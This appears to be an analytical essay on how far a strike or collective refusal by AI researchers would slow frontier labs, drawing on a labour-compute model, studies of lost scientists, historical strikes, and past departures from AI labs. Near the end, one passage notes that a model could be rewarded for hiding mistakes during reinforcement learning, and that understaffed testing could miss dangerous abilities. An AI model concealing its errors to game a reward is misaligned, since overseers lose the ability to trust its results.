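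Their baseline calculation gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. But it treats a given amount of compute as equally useful however large the models become. Techniques that work on small models can fail on large ones, so a lab may have to run larger tests as its models grow. They therefore repeated the calculation, measuring compute by how many tests near the size of the largest models it could run, and got −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that a lab needs researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions.

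The reversal occurs because the price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a test on a frontier-sized model rose faster than wages as models grew. The same spending record therefore looks like substitution between compute and researchers when compute is counted in chips, but like use of the two in fixed proportions when it is counted in large experiments.

How much a strike would slow a lab depends heavily on how easily compute can replace labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 and labour's weight, a, at 0.4, a lab that lost 90% of its labour would keep 0.56 of its speed and lose 2.7 months of progress out of six. With an elasticity of zero, where labour and compute are needed in fixed proportions, it would keep 0.10 of its speed and lose 5.4 months. A 30% stoppage would set the lab back 0.7 months in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

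Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The headcounts do not separate researchers from sales staff, and for many of the years Whitfill and Wu had to piece wages together from sources such as job advertisements. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute that year on final training runs, which produced released models, and 90% on experiments. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a small share at MiniMax and Z.ai. Part of the gap between the two OpenAI figures may come from different definitions of training. Whitfill and Wu say that if the ratio of research to training compute changed much over time, their second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

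When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, the baseline figure fell to 1.49, and when they priced compute differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a figure below 1 means that labour and compute are complements rather than substitutes. They also point out that if the baseline were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. Both worked on a paper by Cunningham and colleagues a year later, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

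The baseline result is especially hard to believe for a near-total refusal. An elasticity of 2.58 implies that a lab with no researchers would still advance at 43% of its old speed, but in the years the data cover, nobody else could have chosen or interpreted the experiments. (AI systems that can do so would count as labour in the formula.) The estimate describes modest changes in the mix of people and chips, and gives no information about a lab with a tenth of its staff.

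Yearly figures also reflect adjustments that take time, such as reorganising teams around a new cluster. A company surprised by a strike would have less time to adjust, so the elasticity is probably lower over six months than over several years. For a large stoppage, the table's rows for elasticities of 1 and 0.5 are therefore better guides than the row for perfect substitutes.

### What researchers themselves expect

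Interviews with lab researchers have mostly asked about the opposite case, in which labour suddenly becomes abundant. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked researchers how much faster a past project of at least a month would have gone if they had had copies of themselves working 30 times faster. The researchers expected to use their experiments much better, but thought that waiting for the experiments to run would limit progress.

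*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical lab with the same compute as a lab today but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this lab to make much less progress should also expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

This reasoning doesn't hold if labour and compute are complements. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a at 0.4, cutting labour to a tenth reduces speed to 0.22, while multiplying it by ten raises speed only to 1.56. No amount of extra labour could raise speed above 1.67, because compute becomes the limit. The researchers Forethought interviewed could therefore be right that compute would limit what a very large number of AI researchers could achieve, and a strike by most human researchers could still slow progress greatly, so the interviewees' answers are weak evidence that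 labs could manage without people.

A rough historical comparison suggests a smaller slowdown. If 82% of Anthropic's staff stopped work, the company would still have as many people as at the end of 2024, when it was already a frontier lab, and several times as much compute as it had then. But the 2024 staff were a complete organisation working on smaller models. The people left after a refusal would be those who had declined to join, and they might include nobody who understood some essential part of the system.

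Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would help to estimate a but would be less useful for predicting the effect of a strike. With a at 0.4, doubling the researchers raises speed by 25% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 40% with perfect substitutes, and managers' guesses could easily be too rough to show the difference. Asking about progress with a tenth of the staff would distinguish the two cases much better.

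### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that progress is proportional to research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a correction for what economists call stepping on toes, where people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. This correction also reduces the estimated effect of a strike, because some of the lost work would have been duplication. If progress rose only with the square root of effort, an assumption used here purely for illustration, a 90% stoppage at an elasticity of 1 would delay progress by 2.2 months instead of 3.6, and a 30% stoppage by 0.4 months instead of 0.8.

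People who stay may also work more slowly, because they resent doing the strikers' work or sympathise with them. If 30% of labour stops and everyone else becomes 10% less productive, L falls to 0.63 and the lab loses 1.0 months instead of 0.8. The lab would also be harder to coordinate without the people who knew which team was doing what. Managers could offset some of this by cancelling their least promising projects.

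The formula's largest omission is probably that one stopped team can block others. It adds all labour together, as if a data engineer could take over from someone who designs networks. Suppose a lab has ten equally important teams, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between teams and 1 between labour and compute, and 27% of its labour stops. If the strikers come evenly from every team, speed falls to 0.88 of normal and the lab loses 0.7 months. If the same number come from only three teams, each losing nine tenths of its people, effective labour falls to 0.27 of normal and the lab loses 2.4 months. Managers would move people into those teams, but the newcomers' lack of tacit knowledge would limit how much they could do.

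The formula measures delay, but a company deciding whether to concede will also care about money. Anthropic uses a single pool of compute for research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware, and customers want more than it can supply. It could use the chips that strikers left idle to serve customers. A research strike could delay the next model but raise the company's revenue for a few months, giving it less reason to settle quickly.

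## What happens to research when leading scientists leave?

The formula only turns assumptions about labour and compute into an estimated delay. Economists have studied what happens in practice when university departments, groups of collaborators and whole fields of science lose important members.

To measure how losing a scientist affects research, economists look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the research, such as a sudden death or a political purge, removes a scientist. They then compare the people left behind with similar people who lost nobody. Comparing a team's output before and after a resignation can mislead. People often leave because the work is going badly, so output might have fallen even if they had stayed.

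### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, which left some departments without many of their people and others unaffected. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed the facilities of some departments but not others. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used both events to compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings and equipment.

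A 10% loss of human capital, meaning scientists and their skills, reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the department did not recover in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital, meaning facilities, temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of a ranking of 100 would drop about eight places after losing a tenth of its human capital and about two after losing a tenth of its facilities.

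People therefore mattered about four times as much as facilities. In the formula, a small percentage loss of labour reduces speed a/(1 − a) times as much as an equal percentage loss of equipment, so a ratio of four implies that a is 0.8, twice the value in the worked case. With an elasticity of 1, a six-month stoppage by 30% of a lab's labour would then set progress back by 1.5 months instead of 0.8.

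But 0.8 is almost certainly too high for AI, because physicists and mathematicians in the 1930s needed far less equipment than a company that spends most of its research budget on chips. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at modern research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and lasting fall in output.

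Waldinger's explanation for the lasting damage applies more directly to AI labs. Departments that lost star scientists suffered much larger declines, because they lost both the stars' own work and the other successful scientists the stars would have attracted.

The scientists who kept their posts fared better than their departments. Those who lost colleagues from their own university, even very good ones, were no less productive afterwards. But losing a co-author of average quality reduced an average scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Scientists apparently benefited much more from writing papers with good colleagues than from working near them. At a frontier lab, where hundreds of people may contribute to one model, a much larger share of the staff work together as co-authors do.

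### Collaborators of a star

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied collaborators more closely. They identified 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They left out another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have foreseen, because those colleagues might have changed their plans in advance. The 112 had an average of 47 co-authors on medical school faculties. For comparison, the economists chose co-authors of leading scientists who had not died, matching these co-authors by career age and prior publications.

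After a star scientist died, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed lower. Across 47 collaborators, that is roughly equal to losing the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to the work the star would have produced.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas that they could not replace. Output fell more steeply among collaborators who worked on subjects similar to the star's, and among collaborators of the most cited stars. Losing only the star's labor should have most affected those who were working with the star at the time. Their output fell further than that of other collaborators, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The star's influence over research funding made no detectable difference.

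The loss of a scientist's ideas may take years to affect colleagues. A UC San Diego summary of an early draft reported that the effects were permanent but did not appear until several years after the death, and that current collaborations were unaffected. If the same is true of AI researchers, the remaining staff would miss the strikers' labour at once, but a six-month strike would end before they missed the strikers' ideas.

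### Inventors who lost a partner

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied ordinary inventors, whose work is closer to what companies do than eminent professors' published papers are. They combined American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to find inventors who had died early, and counted 4,714 in a 2015 draft. Their online appendix defines an early death as one at 60 or younger and includes only inventors who had at least one co-inventor. They compared the surviving partners with the partners of "placebo" inventors, whom they treated as if they had died.

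Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, was down 15%. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption at the firm, the loss of the dead inventor's contacts, and the loss of guidance from a more accomplished colleague as main causes. The losses came from close-knit teams. People who invent together for years become more productive as a pair, an advantage that neither can take to a new partner and that the economists call team-specific capital.

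A replacement as able as the person who left would therefore still produce less at first. The effect of a refusal also depends on whether the team stays together. Strikers who stop and return together keep their team-specific capital. If they resign and join different employers, they lose it, but if a rival hires the whole team, the rival gains it.

Pay can also be a misleading measure of scarcity. The survivors' inventive output fell almost four times as much as their earnings, so pay reflected only part of what the partnership had produced.

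### The whole field

Losing a leading scientist can badly hurt a team while the wider field carries on. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying 452 star life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active.

To define a star's field, they took each paper the star's laboratory published in the last five years of the star's life and used a search algorithm to find articles on the same subject. The algorithm compared keywords, titles and abstracts and did not use information about who had worked with whom. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields, typically containing a few dozen articles when the star died. The economists compared them with 31,142 subfields of living stars, chosen because their defining papers matched those of the dead stars in journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations.

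Collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield after the star's death, relative to the comparison group. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The total rose by about 5%, too small a change to distinguish from zero.

The 8.6% rise in papers by non-collaborators outweighs the 20.7% fall in papers by collaborators because collaborators wrote only about 11% of a subfield's papers before the death. The fall removes about 2% of the subfield's papers, while the rise adds almost 8%.

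Most of the newcomers came from other subfields and were not the star's old competitors. They brought newer ideas and wrote papers unusually likely to become highly cited. After a star's death, non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. Few of the stars had held formal power to keep these people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure.

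This is the best evidence in the economics literature for the "someone else will do it" argument, but it has two limits. The counts leave out the star's own papers, so total output may have fallen even if the counts did not. The newcomers also wrote less elsewhere when they moved into the star's subfield, so their overall output did not rise to make up for the work that the star and the collaborators no longer did.

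The second limit matters less for AI. People who want to slow frontier AI care how much work goes into it, so it would not help them if the replacements neglected robotics or biology to do that work.

### Why the answers differ

The studies give different answers largely because some measure the effect on a department and others the effect on a field. When a physicist moved from a German department to an American university, it was a loss to the department but not to physics as a whole. The comparison of subfields counts newcomers as a gain and ignores the places they left. Department-level results are the better guide for a company threatened with a refusal, while field-level results are more useful for judging the effect on the pace of AI as a whole.

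Collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8% in one of the studies by Azoulay and co-authors and by 20.7% in the other. The smaller figure covers everything the collaborators wrote, adjusted for quality, while the larger covers only their papers in the star's own subfield. The two samples differ, but the most likely explanation is that many collaborators moved to other subjects after the star's death. Managers at an AI lab would probably try to prevent this by assigning people to the work left behind.

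In the subfields, collaborators' output kept falling and newcomers' output kept rising for years after the scientist's death. The rise took about five years to fully offset the decline. A field that looks undamaged after ten years may therefore have been weaker in the first two, and a refusal meant to buy time for safety work or regulation needs only that early delay.

### From universities to AI labs

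The 452 deaths in the study of subfields occurred over 29 years, about 16 a year, among a group of 12,935 elite scientists. Each subfield could therefore draw on a large profession that was otherwise intact. A collective refusal would remove leading scientists, their collaborators and many likely newcomers at the same time, so AI would probably recover less well than these studies suggest. The studies are a better guide to the effect of a few resignations.

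Only Waldinger studied many people leaving at once, and he found large, lasting damage. But the government that dismissed the scientists went on to control the universities, and the war made physics departments harder to rebuild. A frontier lab that lost the same share of its staff would be recruiting in far better conditions.

The newcomers in the life sciences could also read the star's papers and apply for grants from the same federal agency, whereas outsiders to a frontier lab lack both its secret methods and its chips. Azoulay and colleagues caution that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for access will probably favour insiders, and they leave open whether their findings apply to companies. They checked clinical trials, the part of medicine closest to these conditions, and found effects of similar size, but had too few cases to be sure.

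Secrecy keeps outsiders away from a company's work, but the company can give anyone it hires full access on the first day. The refusers' code, experiment records and training recipes belong to the company, so a new employee inherits much more than a biologist could learn from a dead colleague's papers. Only the tacit knowledge would be missing. The main barrier to replacing the refusers is therefore finding willing people, and a lab can offer pay that no university could match.

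Money would help most if the staff of only one lab refused, because that lab could still hire from its rivals. Even then, Waldinger's result suggests it would have to pay extra, because the colleagues who used to attract new people would be gone.

Dismissal and death are also permanent, whereas strikers can come back. Strikers can still answer a colleague's question about an old experiment if they choose to, and the company knows it may need them again. A mass resignation is closer to the natural experiments than a strike is.

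Even so, the studies give some idea of how much productivity the remaining staff would lose. In the earlier illustration, 30% of a lab's labour stopped for six months, the remaining staff became 10% less productive, and the lab lost 1.0 months of progress. With a 5% drop in productivity, the low end for collaborators of star scientists who died, the lab would lose 0.9 months. With a 15% drop, the figure for surviving inventors, it would lose 1.1 months. The 15% figure is for eight years after a death, so it is too high for a short stoppage, but each of those inventors had lost only one partner, while the lab's remaining staff would have lost many colleagues.

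## How have employers coped when scarce skilled workers stopped work?

The scientists in the economists' studies died or lost their posts, so nobody could bargain with them and few of their colleagues had prepared for their absence. An employer facing a strike has more choices. It can plan ahead, bring in substitutes, cut its service, make concessions or dismiss the strikers. Three stoppages by skilled, hard-to-replace workers ended very differently. The US government dismissed its striking air traffic controllers in 1981 and kept most flights running. Boeing settled with its engineers in 2000, after aircraft deliveries had nearly stopped. In South Korea, trainee doctors stayed off work for 18 months, and the government eventually dropped about two thirds of the plan they opposed.

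### The air traffic controllers, 1981

In 1981, American air traffic controllers worked for a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and most belonged to a union called PATCO. The union asked for a raise of $10,000 a year for every controller, a 32-hour week and full retirement benefits after 20 years. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, puts the estimated cost of these demands at $770 million and the FAA's offer at $40 million. Nearly 13,000 controllers walked out on 3 August. Federal employees had no right to strike, and President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return. About 1,650 did, and the other 11,350 lost their jobs.

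The FAA replaced the striking air traffic controllers with some 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike, 900 from the military and about 3,000 supervisors. Many of them worked 60 hours a week. They numbered about a third of the old workforce, and at 60 hours instead of 40 they supplied about half of the old controller-hours. Yet the system could still handle 75–83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Each hour of controllers' work therefore covered roughly 50% more flights than before.

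The FAA coped with the controllers' strike partly by halving peak-hour flights at 22 major airports, Time reported, which spread traffic over the day. It also closed many quiet control towers and moved their staff to busier places, according to AIN (2006), an aviation news service. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986), a study by Congress's audit office, reports that before the strike the agency had believed it employed more controllers than it needed.

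The FAA also had plenty of warning. *"The Rise and Demise of PATCO" Reconstructed* (Hurd and Kriesky, 1986) quotes the FAA's director of air traffic, who in 1980 called a strike "inevitable." The union had started preparing for one in 1978, so by the time its members walked out, the FAA had a contingency plan and had worked out where to send the military controllers.

Replacing the strikers permanently took much longer. More than 45,000 people applied within four weeks, and the government had tested over 400,000 by 1992, according to Broach (1998), in *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992*. But controllers had normally needed four to five years to qualify fully. The government waived some rules and cut that time by about half, though only about half of the recruits completed training. Many learned from controllers who had only just qualified themselves.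 One controller told GAO that, eight months after fully qualifying, they were already training a second student, against their will.

The number of fully qualified air traffic controllers fell from about 13,200 before the 1981 strike to 3,400. It had risen to 8,315 by September 1985, and GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) found 10,800 in September 1990, still about 2,400 below the pre-strike level. Broach dates the full recovery to mid-1992, almost eleven years after the walkout.

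Between 1981 and 1985, the FAA regained fully qualified controllers at a rate of less than 1% of the original number a month. The illustration of a lab that recovers a tenth of its labour each month uses a rate more than ten times as fast. An AI lab might recover faster than the FAA did, because it could take back strikers, whom the FAA had barred for life. But the controllers' case suggests that an employer can call on its reserves within days and then has to wait years for new experts.

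Air traffic recovered before staffing did. In the first half of 1985, the 74 major facilities that GAO studied handled 7% more traffic than in the first half of 1981, with 23% fewer controllers, counting trainees. Overtime across the system had risen from 377,000 hours a year to 908,000.

The strike's cost also failed to make the government settle. Airlines reported losing nearly $30 million a day, a rate at which their losses would have exceeded the estimated cost of the union's demands in 26 days. But the airlines bore those losses, and the government could afford to offset some of them. A former striker who later led what remained of the union told AIN that the FAA paid the airlines subsidies to keep them quiet. *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike*, published in the left-leaning magazine Dollars & Sense, argued that airlines could also use the cuts in flights as an excuse to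 drop their least profitable routes.

Conceding would also have cost the government far more than $770 million, because other federal employees would have asked for similar terms. Hurd and Kriesky argue that the administration and the FAA's managers also wanted to destroy the union. If so, the threat of a strike could hardly have deterred them, since a strike gave them the opportunity to do it. Many strikers misjudged the administration. "I thought Reagan was bluffing," one of them said.

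### The Boeing engineers, 2000

On 9 February 2000 about 17,000 engineers and technicians at Boeing, mostly around Seattle, walked out over a new contract. Among other things, the company wanted them to pay part of their health insurance premiums. Their union, SPEEA, had no strike fund, and its only earlier strike had lasted a day.

But Boeing could not deliver aircraft without some of the strikers, because federal rules required a final approval of each one and union members did that work. CNNMoney (2000) reported that, according to the union, Boeing could not bring back retirees to do it because the FAA would accept only inspectors with up-to-date certification. Braham wrote in the engineering magazine Machine Design that a single aircraft might need signatures from more than 50 FAA-authorised engineers. By the union's count, all but 24 of the 416 such engineers in the Seattle area were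 on strike.

Boeing delivered 27 of the 42 jets it had planned for February, many of which had been nearly finished when the strike began, and only three in March, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2000). The site is partisan, but its February shortfall of 15 matches the "at least 15" missed deliveries that CBS News reported. If its March figure is also right, Boeing missed more than 15 deliveries in total.

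During the 2000 strike, Boeing began hiring short-term contractors for engineering and technical work, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2000), though he did not know how many. In March it declared an impasse in talks and imposed its first offer, which 99% of the members had rejected, on staff who were still working. AVweb's *The Boeing Strike*, a striker's account, says imposing the offer hardened the strikers' resolve, though some engineers gradually returned to work because few had prepared for a long strike.

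Boeing was in a poor position to wait out the strike. It was just starting to recover from heavy losses in 1997 and 1998, and American Airlines and United Airlines had to rearrange their schedules when their new aircraft did not arrive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Strikers OK Contract, Return to Work*. Boeing had insisted that it would not add money to its offer, but The Christian Science Monitor's *White-collar Boeing strike sends message* (2000) reported that it then dropped its proposed cuts to health and life insurance and added bonuses of up to $2,500. More than 70% of those voting accepted the contract. Because the strikers returned to their jobs, Boeing did not have to rebuild its workforce.

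The bonuses would have cost at most about $43 million for 17,000 people, roughly the price of one small airliner at the time. The strike did a lot of harm and the demand was cheap to meet, so Boeing had good reason to settle. Its engineers were not asking it to stop building aircraft. Withholding their signatures could block deliveries and hurt Boeing immediately, but it gave them no leverage over research because it could not delay a design that would be ready in five years.

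### South Korea's trainee doctors, 2024–2025

In February 2024, more than 10,000 South Korean trainee doctors left their hospital jobs in protest at a government plan to relieve a doctor shortage. The plan would have raised medical school admissions from about 3,000 students a year to about 5,000. Doctors' groups said the schools could not teach so many, while critics accused them of opposing the increase to protect their future incomes.

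Trainees had made up about 40% of the physicians in general hospitals, according to *Is a breakthrough finally in sight in Korea's longest ever doctors' strike?* The state used other medical staff to cover for them, but hospitals delayed operations and cancelled appointments, and some emergency rooms closed for a time. In September a woman in her 70s collapsed in Gumi, and more than ten hospitals turned her away. A hospital in another city admitted her, and she died the next day. The Independent's *South Korea will boost medical school admissions to tackle physician shortage*, by contrast, describes the nationwide disruption as modest. Neither article gives the number of treatments hospitals carried out, so their output can't be compared with the 75–83% of flights that kept running in 1981.

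The South Korean government's threats had little effect. By July 2024 it had dropped its plan to suspend the strikers' medical licences, according to JURIST's *South Korea will not suspend licences for striking trainee doctors* (2024). Suspensions would have kept doctors out of hospitals that were short of staff, so the licence requirement that made trainees hard to replace also made them awkward to punish. Reagan could fire striking air traffic controllers because he was prepared to do without them for years.

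Concessions did not end the dispute quickly either. The government admitted 1,500 extra students in 2025 instead of 2,000. In March 2025 it offered to return to about 3,000 places if all the trainees came back, Reuters reported, but the response was lukewarm. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had made the plan, lost office in April 2025 after declaring martial law the previous December. That same month, before his successor, Lee Jae Myung, took office, the government set the 2026 intake at the old 3,058. In August the government agreed to let hospitals rehire the doctors who had resigned and to address their concerns about conscription, according to The Star's *South Korea paves way for trainee doctors’ return to hospitals* (2025). The trainees began returning on 1 September, 18 months after they had left, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

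The dispute over medical school places ended in a compromise that the doctors' association did not accept. In February 2026 the government decided to admit 490 more students in 2027, for a total of 3,548, and to raise the total to 3,871 by 2031. The average increase over the five years is 668 a year, a third of the original plan. The extra students must work in their regions for ten years after graduating, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *As gov't sets med school quota hike for coming years* (2026). The association's president walked out of the meeting before the vote.

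It is hard to say how much of this the strike achieved. The government offered to drop the increase before Yoon's removal, which suggests that the trainees' absence hurt. But his removal had other causes, and a new president ended the stand-off. The trainees stayed out for five months after the government offered most of what they wanted, which suggests that an employer cannot count on a concession to bring workers back at once.

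### What AI researchers could withhold

Frontier labs have a good deal of slack. Managers could cancel the least promising experiments, much as the FAA closed its quiet towers, and assign the remaining staff to the next training run. Labs could still use idle chips to serve paying customers, while Boeing could do nothing with an aircraft that nobody had approved. But a lab may lack time. The FAA had no rival ready to take over American airspace in 1981, whereas a lab that loses six months may lose its customers to a competitor. This pressure is greatest when only one lab's staff stop work. If staff at every lab stop together, the field as a whole slows more, but no lab gains on the others, so each has less reason to give in.

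AI researchers have no equivalent of the Boeing engineers' signatures, because nobody needs a licence to train a model. Labs test models for dangerous abilities before release, and staff might delay a launch by refusing to run or approve those tests. But where only the company's own policy requires the tests, managers can reassign the work or change the policy. A law requiring named, qualified people to approve each release would give those people much more power over releases, but not over the research that leads to the next model.

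Researchers could instead withhold tacit knowledge. They may be scarcer than the controllers were, especially those who have directed large training runs, but scarcity protects them less than a legal requirement would, because a manager may risk using less experienced people. The FAA took that risk when its controllers stopped work, but Boeing could not because of the legal requirement.

Labs can also bear large losses, because their investors already accept heavy spending in the hope of much larger profits later. A strike would hurt a lab most when it needed to look dependable, as Boeing did after two bad years. Anthropic would have found a strike especially awkward in the autumn of 2026, with its share sale pending. But the size of the demand matters at least as much as the timing. Dropping one military contract would cost a lab about as little, relative to its business, as the insurance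 terms cost Boeing. If staff instead told managers to stop building more capable models, managers might respond as the US government did, by accepting years of disruption.

Public sympathy seems to have mattered less than whether employers could keep operating. Pew Research Center's *In Showdown with Air Traffic Controllers, the Public Sided with Reagan* reports a Gallup poll taken a few days after the dismissals, in which 59% of Americans approved of Reagan's handling of the strike and only 28% thought controllers should be permitted to strike. Butterworth and colleagues attribute the controllers' lack of support to the attention that the press and the government gave to the $10,000 raise. Public approval made the dismissals easier, but the government could hardly have stood by them if most aircraft had been grounded. Korean doctors were also accused of greed, yet they got most of the increase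 in medical school places cancelled.

Researchers who asked for slower development would be hard to accuse of greed, because they would be asking for nothing for themselves, but their pay would make it easy to call them privileged. The public would probably not feel strongly about the strike, because a delayed model would not strand travellers or close emergency rooms. In that case, the strikers would face less anger than the controllers did, but the company would face less pressure to settle.

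Researchers may also lose the advantage of surprise. People have discussed a collective refusal openly since the spring of 2026, and a lab that takes the idea seriously can train deputies, plan which projects to drop and ask its experts to write down what they know. A concealed research strike, like the one DeepMind staff proposed, would give labs less notice than a public pledge.

### When the work goes on but gets worse

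Employers can keep up output during a stoppage while its quality falls. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) used records of individual hospital stays to compare patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004 with other patients, allowing for lasting differences between hospitals and for patients' demographic characteristics and how ill they were. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital and 5.7% more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. If 20 in every 1,000 patients would normally die in hospital, an 18.3% increase means three or four more deaths per 1,000.

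An earlier version of the study found slightly larger effects, 19.4% and 6.5%, and little change in who the patients were, how ill they were or how intensively the hospitals treated them. Judged by the amount of treatment, the hospitals would therefore have seemed to be coping.

*Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2003) links a long strike at a tyre factory to defective tyres. Bridgestone/Firestone hired replacement workers during the strike, which took place at its plant in Decatur, Illinois, in the mid-1990s. In August 2000 the company recalled 6.5 million tyres whose treads could separate, and a disproportionate number of the faulty ones came from Decatur. Krueger and Mas used several independent sets of data to compare Decatur's tyres from before, during and after the dispute with tyres from other plants. Decatur tyres from the years of the dispute failed significantly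 more often and did worse in the company's own engineering tests.

The replacement workers' lack of skill doesn't explain the timing of the defects well. Defects were especially common in early 1994, when the company was demanding wage concessions and the regular workforce was still making the tyres. They were common again in late 1995 and early 1996, when many replacements worked beside permanent staff, including returned strikers. Resentment may have harmed quality as much as inexperience did. The company also ran 12-hour rotating shifts during the strike, and fatigue may have contributed, as NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products* notes.

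Krueger and Mas attributed at least 40 deaths to Decatur tyres made during the dispute, according to Econ-Atrocity's *Blowout*. Firestone denied that the dispute was a factor, according to Quality Magazine, which links the recalled tyres to 271 deaths. Krueger and Mas's study covers a single plant, where something else could have changed at the same time, so it is weaker evidence than the data from twenty years of nurses' strikes. But it shows how long the harm can stay hidden, since the recall came more than four years after the second peak in defects.

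During the controllers' strike, the FAA avoided an early drop in safety by cutting traffic until the remaining staff could handle it. The NTSB found in 1981 that the agency had not compromised any basic procedure, and *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace* found fewer controller errors per flight operation after the strike than before it, in data up to July 1982. Safety slipped later, when traffic had grown back faster than the workforce. In January 1982 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, judged the system as safe as before the strike, but it no longer did after examining GAO's data for 1985.

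An AI lab that lost many of its researchers could make the same choice and do less until it had enough people to do the work well. But no agency requires a lab to slow development when it has too few people to check its models, and a lab with a rival close behind would be tempted to keep to its schedule. The lab would notice some kinds of poor work. If an inexperienced engineer chooses a bad mix of data, for example, the model scores badly and the lab loses time. Other kinds would be harder to notice, because scores may go up if the checker used in reinforcement learning rewards a model for hiding a mistake, and the release isn't delayed if a tired or untrained team misses a dangerous ability in testing.

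A stoppage could therefore barely slow development while making the results less safe. The risk is highest when the strikers include the people who test and monitor models, since a lab can drop that work without delaying its next release. One version of the proposed pledge would reduce this risk by having participants keep coming to work but do only safety research. It would not help with overwork or resentment among the people building the models, and if Decatur is a guide, those problems could be worst after the strikers return.

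## Were AI labs slowed by losing researchers, and how fast did they rebuild?

No frontier lab is known to have faced a strike, but several have lost much of a senior team in a short time. These departures are a closer comparison than strikes by air traffic controllers or doctors, because the people who left did the work that a refusal would withhold. But almost all of them were soon doing the same work for another company. If a lab fell behind after they left, they were probably hard to replace, but if they founded a rival that reached the frontier, the work continued elsewhere.

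The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a common measure of where each lab stood. In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under four weeks of progress. Epoch AI updates old scores as it adds tests, so a few scores differ by a point or two from those published in the spring.

### The founders of Anthropic

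Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, resigned at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues, partly because they wanted to give safety more weight. Several of them had helped build GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time. One was Tom Brown, who is listed first on the paper that introduced it.

OpenAI stayed ahead after losing the researchers who founded Anthropic. Its next major model, GPT-4, came out in March 2023 and led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's Claude 2 was almost seven points behind GPT-4 in July 2023. Anthropic caught up in February 2024, about three years after its founding, when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2.

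Losing Amodei's group may still have slowed OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training GPT-4 took about 66 times as much computation as training a model of the GPT-3 generation. With that much extra compute, even a weaker team could have built something much better than GPT-3. OpenAI also kept hiring, and nobody knows whether GPT-4 would have come out sooner if the group had stayed.

The departure's effect on the field is easier to see, because it added a frontier lab. The top position on the index has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks. Anthropic set the record in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, and Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, shows Claude Fable 5.2 in front in November with a score of 174. People who left partly out of concern for safety created one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, which probably gave every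 lab more reason to hurry.

### OpenAI after the departures of 2024

Senior people left OpenAI in two waves in 2024. In May the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned along with Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him. The team's members, about 20 people, studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. By one count, seven safety researchers, including these two, had left within six months, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In September the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left at the same time as the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice-president of research, Barret Zoph.

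Anthropic took the lead a month after Sutskever resigned, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 against 128.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI regained the lead in September with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In December its o1 model scored 142.7, which was 7.5 points more than any other lab's best model and equal to about six months of progress. OpenAI built ten of the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026.

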